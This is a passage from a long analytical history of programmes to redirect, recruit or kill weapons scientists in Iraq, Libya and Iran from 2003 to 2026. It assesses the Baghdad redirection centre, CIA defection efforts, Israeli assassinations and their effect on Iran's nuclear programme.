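After the invasion of March 2003, American officials could question Iraqi scientists without Saddam's permission. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led organization that searched for banned weapons, did most of this work. It had about 1,400 staff, many more than UNSCOM or UNMOVIC ever had, according to openDemocracy. Ridolfo reported for Radio Free Europe that General Amin surrendered on April 27. He was number 49 on the American list of the 55 most wanted Iraqis.

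Several detainees kept repeating what they had said before the war. Amir al-Saadi, Saddam's scientific adviser, told German television that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, then surrendered in April 2003. The Americans held him until early 2005. Rihab Taha, who had led much of the biological weapons work, stayed in custody until December 2005. Most of the others were held for less time. In December 2003 The Washington Times (2003) counted eight scientists still in American custody, while Jaffe, in *US sponsors Iraqi scientists*, counted five.

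The Iraq Survey Group called interviews with former officials critical to its findings on the regime's intentions. It concluded that Saddam had no written plan to revive his weapons programs once sanctions ended, but that his lieutenants understood from years of conversation that he wanted to. Site visits could not have established this. Detained officials had an obvious reason to blame everything on Saddam, but searches confirmed what they said about stockpiles.

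The group's most striking nuclear find came from Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's work on enrichment centrifuges and had something to gain by talking. In 1991 he buried documents and centrifuge parts under a rose bush in his Baghdad garden, where UN inspectors never found them. He gave them to the Americans in June 2003, and within months he and his family were living in the United States. A similar bargain had been available to him on paper under Resolution 1441, but he accepted one only after Saddam fell.

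Few Iraqi scientists got that kind of protection. Those who stayed in Baghdad risked attracting insurgents' attention if they worked with Americans, and attackers threatened some of them and killed others. These attacks were part of wider violence against educated Iraqis. Gunmen killed several hundred academics in the years after the invasion, in many fields unrelated to weapons. The police solved few of the murders, and the apparent motives included sectarian hatred, ransom and revenge on members of the Baath party. Some Iraqis blamed foreign intelligence services, but nobody has produced good evidence of a campaign against weapons scientists like the one Israel ran against Egypt's engineers.

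### The redirection program in Baghdad

The occupation authorities had meanwhile put most of Iraq's weapons scientists out of work. Under Saddam, the Military Industrialization Commission had kept many of them on the payroll of its factories, ready to restart the programs. Smallwood and Liimatainen report in *Securing WMD Expertise* that the Coalition Provisional Authority, which governed Iraq until June 2004, broke up the commission and left about 50,000 of its employees idle on very little pay. Most of these employees had never worked on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but they included most of the people who had. A separate order banned senior Baath party members from government jobs, which excluded many of the most experienced experts.

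Before the 2003 invasion, a State Department planning group urged the United States to convert Iraq's arms industry to civilian production, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cooperative Threat Reduction for Conventional Weapons Expertise*. But the department did not announce a program for the scientists until December 18, 2003, nine months after the invasion. The program's two aims, according to Boucher (2003) in *Redirection of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Experts*, were to keep Iraqi experts from helping countries of concern and to use their skills to rebuild Iraq. An official in Baghdad told The Christian Science Monitor that the program was "not about catching people" (*A $20 million carrot to keep WMD scientists in Iraq*). Many Iraqi scientists doubted this because the United States had been detaining their colleagues.

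The program copied the ISTC, but concentrated on reconstruction jobs more than research. It worked through a new Iraqi International Center for Science and Industry, which paid its members a monthly stipend, trained them and helped them write proposals for civilian projects. Gollust (2003) reported for Voice of America that the program would cost up to $20 million over two years. Almost none of the expected money arrived:

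| Source of money | Expected | Received in the first years |
|---|---|---|
| State Department emergency fund | $2 million | $2 million |
| Further US funding | $20 million | None |
| Development Fund for Iraq (oil revenue) | $37.5 million | None |

Smallwood, who ran the center from August 2004 to 2005, blames this partly on confusion in Washington. The State Department, the Energy Department and a private foundation all had plans for Iraqi scientists, so people assumed there was plenty of money. The Energy Department's program took years to start. David Kay, the first head of the Iraq Survey Group, was already criticizing it in March 2004, according to the Arms Control Association (2004).

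For most of the first year, a single American official ran the program in Baghdad alongside other duties at the embassy. Iraq's banks were not working, so getting the stipends into the country took up much of the staff's time. The ISTC in Russia could pay a team that still had its laboratory and its director, but looters had stripped Iraq's factories and university laboratories down to the wiring, leaving the scientists with nowhere to work. Members of the Baghdad center proposed restarting pesticide factories and building water treatment plants, but the center could not pay for any of the large projects.

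By June 2004 the center had an advisory committee of about a dozen senior scientists and had accepted another 40 weapons experts as members. Membership passed 120 over the following year. UPI's *120 Iraqi scientists no more make weapons* (January 2005) relayed a State Department claim that the program had successfully employed about 120 scientists in other fields. Smallwood and Liimatainen, however, report that Iraqi ministries hired two dozen members and universities a few more, while most remained unemployed and lived on the stipend. Many were too frightened to look for work and preferred to stay inconspicuous.

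The center changed little in the next four years. A leaked cable, the State Department's *TRANSITION OF THE IRAQ SCIENTIST ENGAGEMENT PROGRAM (ISEP)* (2009), put the total at just over 140 people and reported that the center's building had been used mainly to hand out stipends. The program was also renting a villa in the protected zone for about $216,000 a year but could not use it properly for training or housing. The department decided to end the stipends by March 2010 and pay for conferences, training and research instead. It also decided to include younger Iraqis with relevant skills who had never worked on weapons.

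The center's 140 members could have been most of the important people in Iraq's weapons programs or a small minority. The State Department said in 2003 that "hundreds" might be eligible, while the biological weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker told Jaffe that Iraq had trained more than a thousand PhDs in weapons work. The stipends may have kept some members away from the insurgents, but nobody compared members with similar scientists outside the program, as Ball and Gerber had done in Russia.

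### Libya, and what it took to keep track of people

Libya renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programs in December 2003, the same month that the State Department announced its plan for Iraq. American and British officials together designed a redirection program for Libya. It competed with the Iraqi program for the same few staff and contributed to a two-month gap in 2004 when the Iraqi center had no American director. During the gap, relationships weakened and the Iraqi program lost records and materials.

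Conditions in Libya were much easier than in Iraq. Muammar Gaddafi's government had invited the inspectors in, still controlled its institutes and was still paying its scientists, so they were less likely to leave. Libya shows that weapons scientists are easy to reach when their government consents, but scientists in that position also tend to need outside support the least.

Without such consent, keeping track of individuals in Iraq required a military defeat, sanctions, the threat of another war and rights of access that UNMOVIC thinks future inspectors are unlikely to get. It also required people who knew the programs. UN inspectors had spent years learning who had done what, but in April 2003 the US government was unwilling to give UNMOVIC any role in Iraq in the short term, according to the Iraq Inquiry. When American redirection officials arrived in Baghdad in January 2004, they knew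 little about who the weapons scientists were. The best-known official list, of about 500 names, left out real experts and included people who had never worked on such weapons. Although the occupying army could search any building in the country, the center made progress only after it recruited senior Iraqis who knew whom to look for, including a former head of the directorate that had dealt with the inspectors.

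### Where Iraqi expertise leaked

Foreign governments and armed groups were also looking for these scientists. The White House budget office's 2004 review, *Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise*, mentions reports that Iran and possibly other countries had approached Iraqi weapons and missile scientists. It gives no details and doesn't name anyone who accepted.

Insurgents began searching for weapons experts soon after the invasion. One group in Baghdad tried to make chemical weapons with the help of an inexperienced local chemist but failed, partly because it lacked expertise, before American investigators broke it up. In September 2006 the leader of al Qaeda in Iraq publicly appealed to weapons scientists to join him: "We are in dire need of you". This suggests that few had come forward by then, although an organization that already had some would presumably still have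 wanted more.

Some Iraqi weapons expertise reached the Islamic State, the successor to al Qaeda in Iraq. In January 2015 an American-led airstrike near Mosul killed a chemical weapons engineer known as Abu Malik. According to the US military, he had worked at Muthanna under Saddam and joined al Qaeda in Iraq in 2005, when the Baghdad center was paying stipends to about 120 people. The Islamic State went on to make crude sulfur mustard and used it in Iraq and Syria in 2015 and 2016. Saddam's program had made the same agent in the 1980s on a far larger scale. It is unclear how much Abu Malik contributed to the group's success, since it also controlled Mosul's university and its laboratories.

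In early 2016 American forces captured Suleiman al-Afari, who had helped run the Islamic State's mustard gas work. Iraqi officials at first described him as a chemical and biological weapons specialist from Saddam's arms industry. He later told an American journalist that he was a geologist at the industry ministry, and that the Islamic State had given him the job after it captured Mosul in 2014. If his account is true, a program limited to known weapons scientists would have missed him.

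## Covert killings of Iranian nuclear scientists, 2007 to 2020

Foreign governments could question and hire Iraq's weapons scientists because Iraq had lost two wars. They had no such access in Iran and had to reach its scientists in secret. An Iranian nuclear specialist died in disputed circumstances in 2007. Between 2010 and 2020, attackers killed five others and wounded a sixth. Israel was probably behind these attacks. The CIA was meanwhile trying to persuade other Iranians to defect.

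### The Amad Plan and SPND

Iran's organized nuclear weapons program, the Amad Plan, grew out of work that began at a physics research center in the late 1980s, according to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015). By the early 2000s, the physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was in charge. The IAEA's information indicated that Iran halted the plan in late 2003, fully documented the work, and cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces to leave little evidence of their purpose. Fakhrizadeh later set up the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND, its Persian initials) near Malek Ashtar University in Tehran. Western analysts generally regard SPND as Amad's successor. Iran told the IAEA that it had never had a coordinated weapons program and that the Amad Plan had not existed as part of one.

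It is less clear how much weapons work continued after 2003. The IAEA concluded that some did, but not as a coordinated effort, and it had no credible indications of any after 2009. Albright, Heinonen and Stricker partly disagree. They argue that documents Israeli agents stole from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 show weaponization efforts continuing after the halt order. The documents also indicate that Amad was meant to produce five warheads.

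The Institute for Science and International Security quotes records of meetings in August and September 2003 at which Amad's leaders planned to shrink the program without losing its staff. They would divide the work into an overt part, which could be explained as civilian or defensive, and a covert part. One leader, Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, insisted that the number of people would not fall. Another, Masoud Alimohammadi, wanted to document everything and keep the best staff in scientific work.

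These records are good evidence of what Iran's program leaders intended in 2003, but not of what their staff were doing in 2010. If the weapons program was dormant by then, killing its scientists could only slow a later restart.

### The disputed death of 2007

Ardeshir Hosseinpour, a specialist in electromagnetism who had worked at Malek Ashtar University, died on January 15, 2007. Iranian officials did not announce his death for six days and blamed fumes from a faulty gas heater. Stratfor, a private American intelligence company, cited sources close to Israeli intelligence who said he had been a Mossad target and had died of radiation poisoning. According to The National Interest's *How Israel Tried to Destroy Iran's Nuclear Program*, both the Iranian government and sources in the Mossad denied this. In a 2014 interview arranged by an Iranian opposition group, Hosseinpour's sister said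 the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, had killed him because he refused to work on the nuclear program.

All of these sources had a reason to prefer their own version, and nobody has published physical evidence. An accident is still possible. Some lists of murdered Iranian scientists include Hosseinpour anyway, so they count six deaths before 2025 rather than five.

### The attacks of 2010 to 2012

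On January 12, 2010, a remote-controlled bomb on a parked motorcycle killed Alimohammadi outside his home in Tehran. He taught physics at the University of Tehran and worked on quantum field theory, which has little to do with weapons. Iran blamed Israel and the United States, while members of the Iranian opposition said the government had killed him for supporting them. The records of the 2003 meetings, which came to light much later, make it more likely that a foreign intelligence service targeted him for his weapons work.

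Iran executed Majid Jamali Fashi for this murder in May 2012, after he said on state television that the Mossad had trained him near Tel Aviv. Confessions on Iranian television are poor evidence. Maziyar Ebrahimi, who also confessed to taking part in the attacks, was innocent and later told the BBC that his interrogators had tortured him. But Western intelligence officials reportedly confirmed that Fashi's confession was genuine.

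On November 29, 2010, motorcyclists attached bombs to the cars of two professors at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran. One bomb killed Majid Shahriari, a nuclear engineer, and injured his wife. The other target, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, heard something hit his car, saw a motorcycle and told his wife to get out. Both survived with injuries. The Institute for Science and International Security describes Shahriari and Abbasi-Davani as key leaders of Amad. Physics World reports that the two men and Alimohammadi had also been involved in SESAME, a civilian project involving both Iran and Israel to build a particle accelerator for research in Jordan.

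Iran put Abbasi-Davani in charge of its Atomic Energy Organization within months of the attack. In June 2011 he announced that Iran would triple its production of uranium enriched to 20 percent.

The next victim, Darioush Rezaeinejad, was much more junior. He was a postgraduate student of electrical engineering who worked at a security research facility, though early reports called him a physics professor. On July 23, 2011, gunmen on a motorcycle shot him outside his home, where he had just arrived with his wife and their young daughter. An Israeli intelligence source told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that this was the first public operation under the Mossad's new head, Tamir Pardo.

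On January 11, 2012, a magnetic bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, the 32-year-old deputy head for commerce at the Natanz enrichment plant. The Israeli military's spokesman said he had no idea who had done it, but added, "I certainly don't shed a tear." US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton categorically denied any American role.

Israel has neither confirmed nor denied carrying out these attacks, but the case against it is strong. American officials reportedly confirmed its involvement, and Western intelligence officials told *Time* magazine that Iran really had broken up two Mossad-backed spy networks. Israel's defense minister, Moshe Ya'alon, said in 2015 that he was not responsible for the life expectancy of Iranian scientists.

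It is less certain who planted the bombs. RANE (2012) thought the bombers were probably local attackers, perhaps from the MEK (an exiled Iranian opposition group), working with foreign money and help in choosing targets. A senior US official later denied that the MEK was involved.

The killings stopped after January 2012. The Obama administration, which was negotiating with Iran, reportedly pressed Israel to end them, and Mossad officials reportedly decided the attacks were too dangerous for their agents. The National Interest's *Israel Tried to 'Eliminate' Iran's Nuclear Program By Killing Scientists* adds that the remaining targets may have been too well guarded. These explanations could all be true, and the danger to agents and the better-guarded targets would suggest Iran's security measures had some success.

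### The killing of Fakhrizadeh

On November 27, 2020, a remote-controlled machine gun killed Fakhrizadeh in his car east of Tehran. He was by far the most senior of the victims, and Israel had wanted him for many years. Iran's foreign minister suggested that Israel was responsible. Iran's intelligence minister said the planner had been a member of the country's own armed forces. Both could be true, since a foreign service could have recruited an Iranian soldier. Israel again neither confirmed nor denied a role, but most outside analysts attribute the attack to the Mossad.

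The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching*, a 2026 argument for continued covert pressure on Iran, describes Fakhrizadeh's killing as different in kind from the earlier ones. He had run both Amad and SPND and understood how all the parts of the program fitted together. The paper argues that his death removed the program's "central node".

### Offers to defect

In 2005 the CIA began a secret program, which officials called "the Brain Drain", to weaken Iran's nuclear program by persuading important people to leave. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA has recruited Iranians to defect* (2007) reports that the agency listed dozens of possible defectors whose removal would do most to slow or stop Iran's progress, and offered them a new home abroad and financial support for life. The White House wanted to spread word of the offer widely through Iranian networks, but the CIA kept the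 program small so that Iranian intelligence would not notice.

By late 2007, fewer than six well-placed Iranians had defected. None was essential to the nuclear program, and none could describe all of it. A former official involved admitted that Iran had replacements for them but insisted, without saying by how much, that "we did slow the program".

The CIA could rarely approach scientists inside Iran, so it invited them to conferences elsewhere. A former intelligence officer described the method to Golden, a journalist who wrote a book about espionage at universities. After consulting Israel, the agency would pick a scientist and give a businessman between $500,000 and $2 million to sponsor a conference on a suitable topic at a respected institute. Neither the institute nor the other speakers knew the money came from the CIA. At the conference, a CIA officer had to get the scientist away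 from his guards for a few minutes to make the offer.

The cost of one such conference would have covered a year of ISTC grants for roughly 400 to 1,500 people at the 2001 average grant. But a defector left the weapons program for good, which an ISTC grant did not require. The former officer told Golden that enough Iranians defected to hinder the weapons program. One was an engineer who had assembled centrifuges and agreed to leave if he could study for a doctorate at MIT.

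*The New Yorker* published a harsher account in 2026, which Slashdot's *America's CIA Recruited Iran's Nuclear Scientists* quotes at length. Kevin Chalker, a former CIA officer, said he offered scientists a comfortable life in the United States with their families and told them they would be assassinated if they refused. He said the Pentagon had suggested killing Iranian scientists, and the CIA had argued for trying to recruit them first: "if they say no, then you can kill them". The magazine found no evidence that Americans had killed any. But other former officials said the CIA sometimes gave the Mossad intelligence that helped it find and kill a scientist.

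Chalker said three-quarters of the many scientists he approached eventually agreed to cooperate. This could be consistent with the small number of defectors in 2007, since some may have defected later or spied from inside Iran. He was also confident that those who refused had been killed, which is harder to believe. Only six deaths are known from before 2025. Even if all six had turned him down, a quarter of the scientists refusing would mean he had approached at most 24 people.

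SpyTalk's *An Astounding Tale of CIA Ops Against Iran* notes that Chalker wanted to repair his reputation after a damaging lawsuit, but adds that the magazine confirmed the main parts of his story and rejected some exaggerations. If those parts are right, American offers and Israeli killings worked together. West German job offers and Israeli threats put similar pressure on Egypt's rocket engineers in the 1960s, but those two governments were not coordinating.

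The defection of Shahram Amiri, a researcher at Malek Ashtar University, went badly. He disappeared in Saudi Arabia in 2009. The Daily Beast reported that Iran accused the Saudis and Americans of abducting him and complained to the United Nations. The United States first denied knowing where he was. ABC News then reported that American intelligence had picked him up and offered to resettle him in exchange for information.

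In July 2010 Amiri returned to Iran, where he said he had escaped from kidnappers. Officials welcomed him as a hero, but the state later imprisoned him and hanged him in 2016 for giving secrets to the United States. His fate probably made other Iranians warier of such offers. His absence probably did not slow anything. The former CIA analyst Paul Pillar, in remarks to AFP that Asharq Al-Awsat carried, urged caution about "how much a difference any one individual might make".

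### Enrichment before and after the killings

Responsible Statecraft's *Iran's nuclear advances went on, even as its scientists were picked off* (2020) uses enrichment figures to argue that the killings achieved little. Production at the main Natanz plant began in February 2007, a month after Hosseinpour's death. By November 2009 Iran had made 1,763 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. (All these weights are for uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process.) The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) gives totals of 3,135 kilograms for October 2010 and 4,922 for November 2011. By May 2015 the total was about 15,970. These totals make it possible to compare average output across the period of the killings:

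| Period | Low-enriched uranium produced | Average per month | Attacks during the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2007 to November 2009 | 1,763 kg | about 55 kg | None |
| November 2009 to October 2010 | 1,372 kg | about 125 kg | Alimohammadi killed |
| October 2010 to November 2011 | 1,787 kg | about 145 kg | Shahriari and Rezaeinejad killed, Abbasi-Davani wounded |
| November 2011 to May 2015 | about 11,050 kg | about 255 kg | Ahmadi Roshan killed |

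The number of centrifuges also rose. Iran was feeding uranium into 3,936 in November 2009 and 6,208 two years later. By May 2015 it had more than 19,000, although an interim agreement had limited its enrichment work since January 2014.

Enrichment did not stall, but it might have grown faster without the killings. The IAEA's figures for enriched uranium are also a poor test of the killings' effect because most of the victims did not run the enrichment plants. Of the four people killed between 2010 and 2012, only Ahmadi Roshan held a post at Natanz, where he handled commercial affairs. Alimohammadi and Shahriari mattered mainly for their knowledge of weaponization, which those figures do not measure.

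The official US estimate of the time Iran needed for weaponization is a more relevant measure. It was still about a year in March 2022, 16 months after Fakhrizadeh's death, which suggests that his death did not cause major, lasting damage. But the estimate was too rough to reflect a delay of a few months, and US officials may not have revised it after each killing.

### The case for delay

Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman that killing scientists had been the most effective way to stop Iran's nuclear program. He said the killings had removed people with valuable experience and frightened others into leaving. He thought they had also delayed the program by years because Iran had to hunt for spies, check equipment for computer viruses and give scientists bodyguards. Hayden was well placed to understand the program, but he had left the CIA in February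 2009, before the first clear assassination.

Fear and precautions could plausibly slow a program more than the loss of a few individuals. RANE wrote in 2012 that a single killing did not necessarily do measurable damage, because hundreds or even thousands of people worked in Iran's program and it had backups for them, but RANE thought the constant threat did have an effect. Patrick Clawson, an Iran specialist in Washington, similarly said the attacks had a chilling effect on the nuclear workforce, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Covert bombing kills another Iranian nuclear scientist*.

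Neither Clawson nor Hayden gave figures for how many people left, how many students chose other subjects, or how many working days Iran lost to security measures. The claim that the killings set Iran back years therefore rests on the judgment of people who knew the secret intelligence, most of whom worked for or with the governments trying to slow Iran down.

### Replacements and other pressures

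Responsible Statecraft's article argues that Iran could replace the dead scientists because its expertise was now homegrown. Iran reserves many university places in science and engineering for children of families it considers loyal. Malek Ashtar University and Imam Hossein University, which has close links to the Revolutionary Guards, also train specialists for the armed forces. But the article gives no enrollment figures, and a new nuclear engineering graduate cannot replace someone who helped run Amad.

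The timing of the killings also supports the argument. Israeli intelligence reportedly thought perhaps fewer than 40 Iranians had the combined knowledge needed for weaponization. If there were 40, and all five people killed between 2010 and 2020 were among them, Israel had killed one in eight over almost 11 years. Ahmadi Roshan and Rezaeinejad probably were not among them, so the real share would be smaller. No scientist died in an acknowledged or suspected Israeli assassination for almost nine years after January 2012. American weapons designers needed about five years to become useful, so Iran had time to train successors, though they would have had trouble acquiring tacit knowledge if little real weapons work was going on.

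The Institute for Science and International Security calls the losses before 2025 disruptive in the short term but manageable in the long term, though it thinks the much larger killings that year did serious damage. Georgia Tech describes the experts whom Israel killed in June 2025 as possible successors to Fakhrizadeh, so even he apparently had several. SPND, which Fakhrizadeh founded, was evidently still functioning four years after his death. Padovan, in *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*, reports that scientists linked to it visited Russian military research institutions at least twice in 2024, looking for laser technology that could help test a weapon design without an explosion.

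Other pressures make it impossible to isolate the effect of the killings. Stuxnet, a computer worm developed by the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2010. Sanctions made it hard to buy parts. An explosion at a missile base in November 2011 killed Hassan Tehrani Moghaddam, a founder of Iran's missile program. USIP, an American institute that studies conflict, also lists the theft of the nuclear archive in 2018 and explosions at Natanz in 2020 and 2021. According to Bergman, Israel had planned sabotage, sanctions and other measures together since 2003, and added the killings to that strategy.

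### Inspections, retaliation and public opinion

Iran accused the IAEA of exposing its scientists' names to the people who killed them. The charge is hard to assess, but in at least one case the attackers would not have needed a leak, because the UN Security Council had named Abbasi-Davani in a public sanctions list in 2007 and described him as a senior scientist at the defense ministry.

Whether or not the charge was fair, the killings gave Iran a reason, or an excuse, to keep its scientists away from inspectors. In June 2010 the Security Council ordered Iran to give the IAEA access to anyone the agency asked to see. As in Iraq, interviews were one of the few ways to learn about work that left little physical evidence. Tobey warned in 2012 that assassinations would make a secret program harder for inspectors to monitor and a diplomatic solution less likely. Iran did sign a nuclear deal three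 years later, but only after the attacks had stopped.

Tobey also expected retaliation. Iran reportedly responded in 2012 with as many as 20 hastily planned attacks on Israeli diplomatic missions around the world, but they had little success.

Analysts disagreed about the Iranian public's reaction. Clawson thought the killings did not provoke a nationalist backlash. Responsible Statecraft's article, written just after Fakhrizadeh's death, says the killings' most lasting effect was to turn ordinary Iranians against Israel and the United States. But it offers no polling and also blames American sanctions and the 2020 killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, so it is hard to say how much the scientists' deaths contributed.

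### The law of December 2020

Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law to expand the nuclear program. According to Agahi, the law required the government to raise enrichment to 20 percent and use more advanced centrifuges. It also required the government to reduce the IAEA's monitoring if Iran did not get relief from sanctions.

Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021. On February 23 it stopped implementing its commitments under the 2015 deal, including the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access than ordinary safeguards, according to the IAEA (2025). The agency could no longer track how many centrifuges Iran was making.

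The killing was only one cause of the law. Members of parliament had been working on the bill before Fakhrizadeh died, and their main complaint was the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal and the sanctions that followed. President Hassan Rouhani's government opposed the bill because it wanted to save the deal. The killing most likely helped the bill's supporters pass it quickly and made it harder for Rouhani to resist.

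Fakhrizadeh's death may have slowed weaponization by an unknown amount, but the law sped up the production of fissile material and made inspectors less likely to notice if Iran decided to build a bomb.

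## Killing scientists in open war, 2025 and 2026

Before 2025, Israel neither confirmed nor denied killing Iranian scientists. On June 13, 2025, it killed nine of them at the start of a war and immediately took responsibility. By the end of the 12-day war it had killed at least 11 senior figures from Iran's past weapons work, about twice as many as had died in the suspected covert attacks since 2007. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and this time Israel also targeted lower-ranking researchers and university departments. Outsiders know fairly well whom Iran lost in 2025, but much less about how far the losses set back its ability to build a bomb.

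### The strikes of June 2025

An Israeli commander who helped plan the killings told The Washington Post that his team had mapped about 100 scientists and then picked the most valuable. The interview was for *Strike on Iran* (2026), a Frontline documentary that PBS made with the Post and the investigative group Bellingcat. The final list had roughly a dozen names, according to the Post's article, reprinted in Jewish World Review. Padovan writes that Israel had marked ten men by November 2024 and spent months tracking their addresses and routines. The men apparently thought they were safe at home, because earlier attackers had usually struck in the street.

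A senior Israeli official said the attackers struck at the same time so that nobody could warn the other targets. The strikes were probably a little more spread out. Frontline reports that the strike that killed Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, the physicist who had opposed cutting staff in 2003, came less than two hours before the one that killed Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who had survived the 2010 car bomb.

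The commander's reason for the operation was that "knowledge is the core asset of any weaponization program". Israel had also weakened Iran's allies in Gaza, Lebanon and Syria, which an Israeli Air Force general said finally made the operation possible, according to Israel Hayom (2025). During the same war, Israel bombed enrichment plants and air defenses, and the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on June 21 (Washington time). Because the killings coincided with this heavy damage to Iran's production of fissile material, their separate effect is hard to measure.

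### How many scientists died

Published totals of scientists killed range from nine to more than 30, mainly because they cover different dates and different kinds of people. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, counted nine on June 14. Israel's army eventually named 11. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, gave the figure of at least 14 physicists and nuclear engineers in an interview that Newser summarized. That figure was already in use on June 19, before the war ended, so it could not include everyone.

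The Institute for Science and International Security later identified 19 people, the 11 on the army's list and eight more from Iranian media. It found no evidence that any of the eight had worked for the Amad Plan or SPND, though little information about them was available. The eight included an antenna specialist, an expert on turbine blades and two or three nuclear scientists. They also included Tahereh Taheri, a chemical engineer married to a man on the army's list, and Majid Tajan Jari, a young AI researcher who died after an explosion in a building across from his home and may not have been a target. Iranian sources disagree about whether another of the eight was an AI specialist or a scholar of international relations.

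The 19 may also include a duplicate. The army's list has an Ali Bakouei Ketrimi, and the Iranian list has an Ali Bekai Karimi, about whom almost nothing is known. These could be two spellings of one man's name.

The highest total, more than 30 dead researchers, comes from the Telegraph article *Iran Sends Surviving Nuclear Scientists into Hiding* (Swan and Nuki, 2025). That could be right if it covers researchers in all fields, but no public list of names exists to check it against. The best-supported figure for people with a documented connection to weapons work is 11.

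### What the dead knew

All 11 had worked at SPND or had ties to it, and six had been senior managers there. The institute traced nine of them back to the Amad Plan. Most had more than one specialty:

| Expertise | People, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Explosives and setting them off | 6 |
| The neutron source that starts the chain reaction | 4 |
| Measuring the results of component tests | 4 |
| Computer simulation of nuclear weapons | at least 3 |
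| Ballistic missiles | 3 |
| Theory of enrichment centrifuges | 2 |
| Nuclear propulsion for submarines | 2 |
| Buying equipment abroad | 2 |

These are mostly weaponization skills. The covert campaign had also killed people with such skills, but one or two at a time, so colleagues could take over. Majid Shahriari, who died in 2010, had published with Abdolhamid Minouchehr, Ahmadreza Zolfaghari and Amir Hossein Feghhi. All three were still working in 2025, and FDD's sources in Western governments described each as one of Iran's few experts in calculating the power of a nuclear explosion. Israel killed all three in the first attacks. Losing them together probably did more damage than losing them over ten years would have, because each could have trained or stood in for the others.

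Their ages ranged from about 47 to 69, with an average of 60. Dino Garner, the defense analyst who wrote the Irregular Warfare Initiative paper, takes their age as a sign that they will be hard to replace. But Iran would soon have had to replace many of them anyway, and it had more than 20 years after Amad to prepare. Ten of the 11 held university posts, five of them at Shahid Beheshti University. They had supervised many graduate students in physics and engineering, but probably only a few of the students learned anything about weapons.

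It is also unclear what the 11 scientists were doing in 2025. FDD's sources said some were working on weaponization at the time. US intelligence had judged in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and IAEA head Rafael Grossi said he had no credible information that it was. These statements could all be true if a few scientists were doing preparatory research without an order to build a weapon. In that case, Israel's killings mostly reduced Iran's ability to build one if it later decided to.

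Iranian officials played down the loss. Mohammad Eslami, the head of the Atomic Energy Organization, told Frontline that the killings had "zero impact" and that the dead were university lecturers who did not work for him. It may be largely true that they did not work for him, but his organization ran the enrichment plants, while the weaponization experts worked for SPND. The president of Shahid Beheshti University acknowledged that the university had lost key people and that filling the gap would take time.

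### Families and neighbors

In June 2025, Israel fired at apartment buildings from a distance, whereas the covert attackers had used guns and small bombs at close range. The weapon that killed Tehranchi had roughly the force of a 500-pound bomb and wrecked his building in northern Tehran from the third floor to the ninth. It also killed the daughter, son-in-law and grandson of Iraj Rasooli, a microbiologist who lived three floors below him. Rasooli told Frontline he knew that Tehranchi was a physicist who ran a university, but not that Tehranchi was important to the government.

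The Post and Bellingcat confirmed that ten civilians died in that building, including a two-month-old baby. They verified 71 civilian casualties across five strikes on scientists, or about 14 per strike. The Jerusalem Post reported this figure as at least 71 people killed. "Casualties" can include the wounded, but the investigators relied partly on death notices and cemetery records, so most of the 71 probably died.

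Another strike hit the Tehran home of Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, who led an SPND group working on explosives, and killed his son. Israel killed Sedighi Saber later in the war, in the northern town of Astaneh-ye Ashrafiyeh. A senior Israeli officer said limiting harm to bystanders had been a major consideration in the planning.

### Pressure on the survivors

Israel tried to stop other scientists from taking the dead men's places. During the war it used social media to warn a much larger group that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons. It also offered money and safety to Iranians who informed on secret nuclear work, so a scientist who joined a weapons project would have to worry about being reported by his colleagues as well as being killed in an Israeli air strike.

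Iran responded by hiding its experts. An Iranian official told The Telegraph that most had moved with their families to safe houses in Tehran or to the north. The Jerusalem Post, summarizing the same report, added that they could no longer teach. At least 15 of about 100 survivors on an Israeli list were reportedly considering changing careers. If that is accurate, the threats may have put more people off weapons work than Israel had killed. Hiding also limits the work of the rest, who can still do calculations in a safe house but cannot easily run a laboratory or train students.

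In August 2025 Iran hanged a nuclear scientist, Roozbeh Vadi, whom it accused of helping Israel kill his colleagues. Ynet's *‘Dead men walking’* reports that, according to Israeli experts, a new generation had already taken over the dead scientists' roles by then. Iran had evidently filled the posts within two months, but that is little evidence of how well the replacements could do the work.

Israel also targeted written knowledge. The institute says Israel destroyed a copy of Iran's nuclear archive in the basement of what was apparently SPND's headquarters. Amad's leaders had decided in 2003 to document everything, and Israeli agents took 110,000 documents in 2018. This makes it hard to believe Garner's claim that, as far as anyone knows, none of the dead scientists' knowledge survives in writing. Iran may well have more copies of the archive, but written records would not replace the skill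 of people who had run the experiments.

### The wider campaign of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met three times in February 2026 but failed to agree on whether Iran could keep enriching uranium. Two days after the third meeting, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran’s Nuclear Program*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the targets went far beyond the nuclear program and included Iran's leaders, military bases and missile factories. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the head of SPND, Hossein Jabal Amelian.

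Israel then began targeting lower-ranking figures. In late March, a strike killed nine people, including Ali Fouladvand, the head of research at SPND. A few days earlier, mourners in the small mountain city of Asara had buried Mohammad Reza Kia, a young nuclear scientist. *Before winding down the war*, a CNN report by Salem and Shalev, found no record of him beyond a few research papers and doctoral study at Amirkabir University from 2010 to 2017. His mother said he had died in an attack. Nobody has publicly explained why he would have been a target, or shown that he was one.

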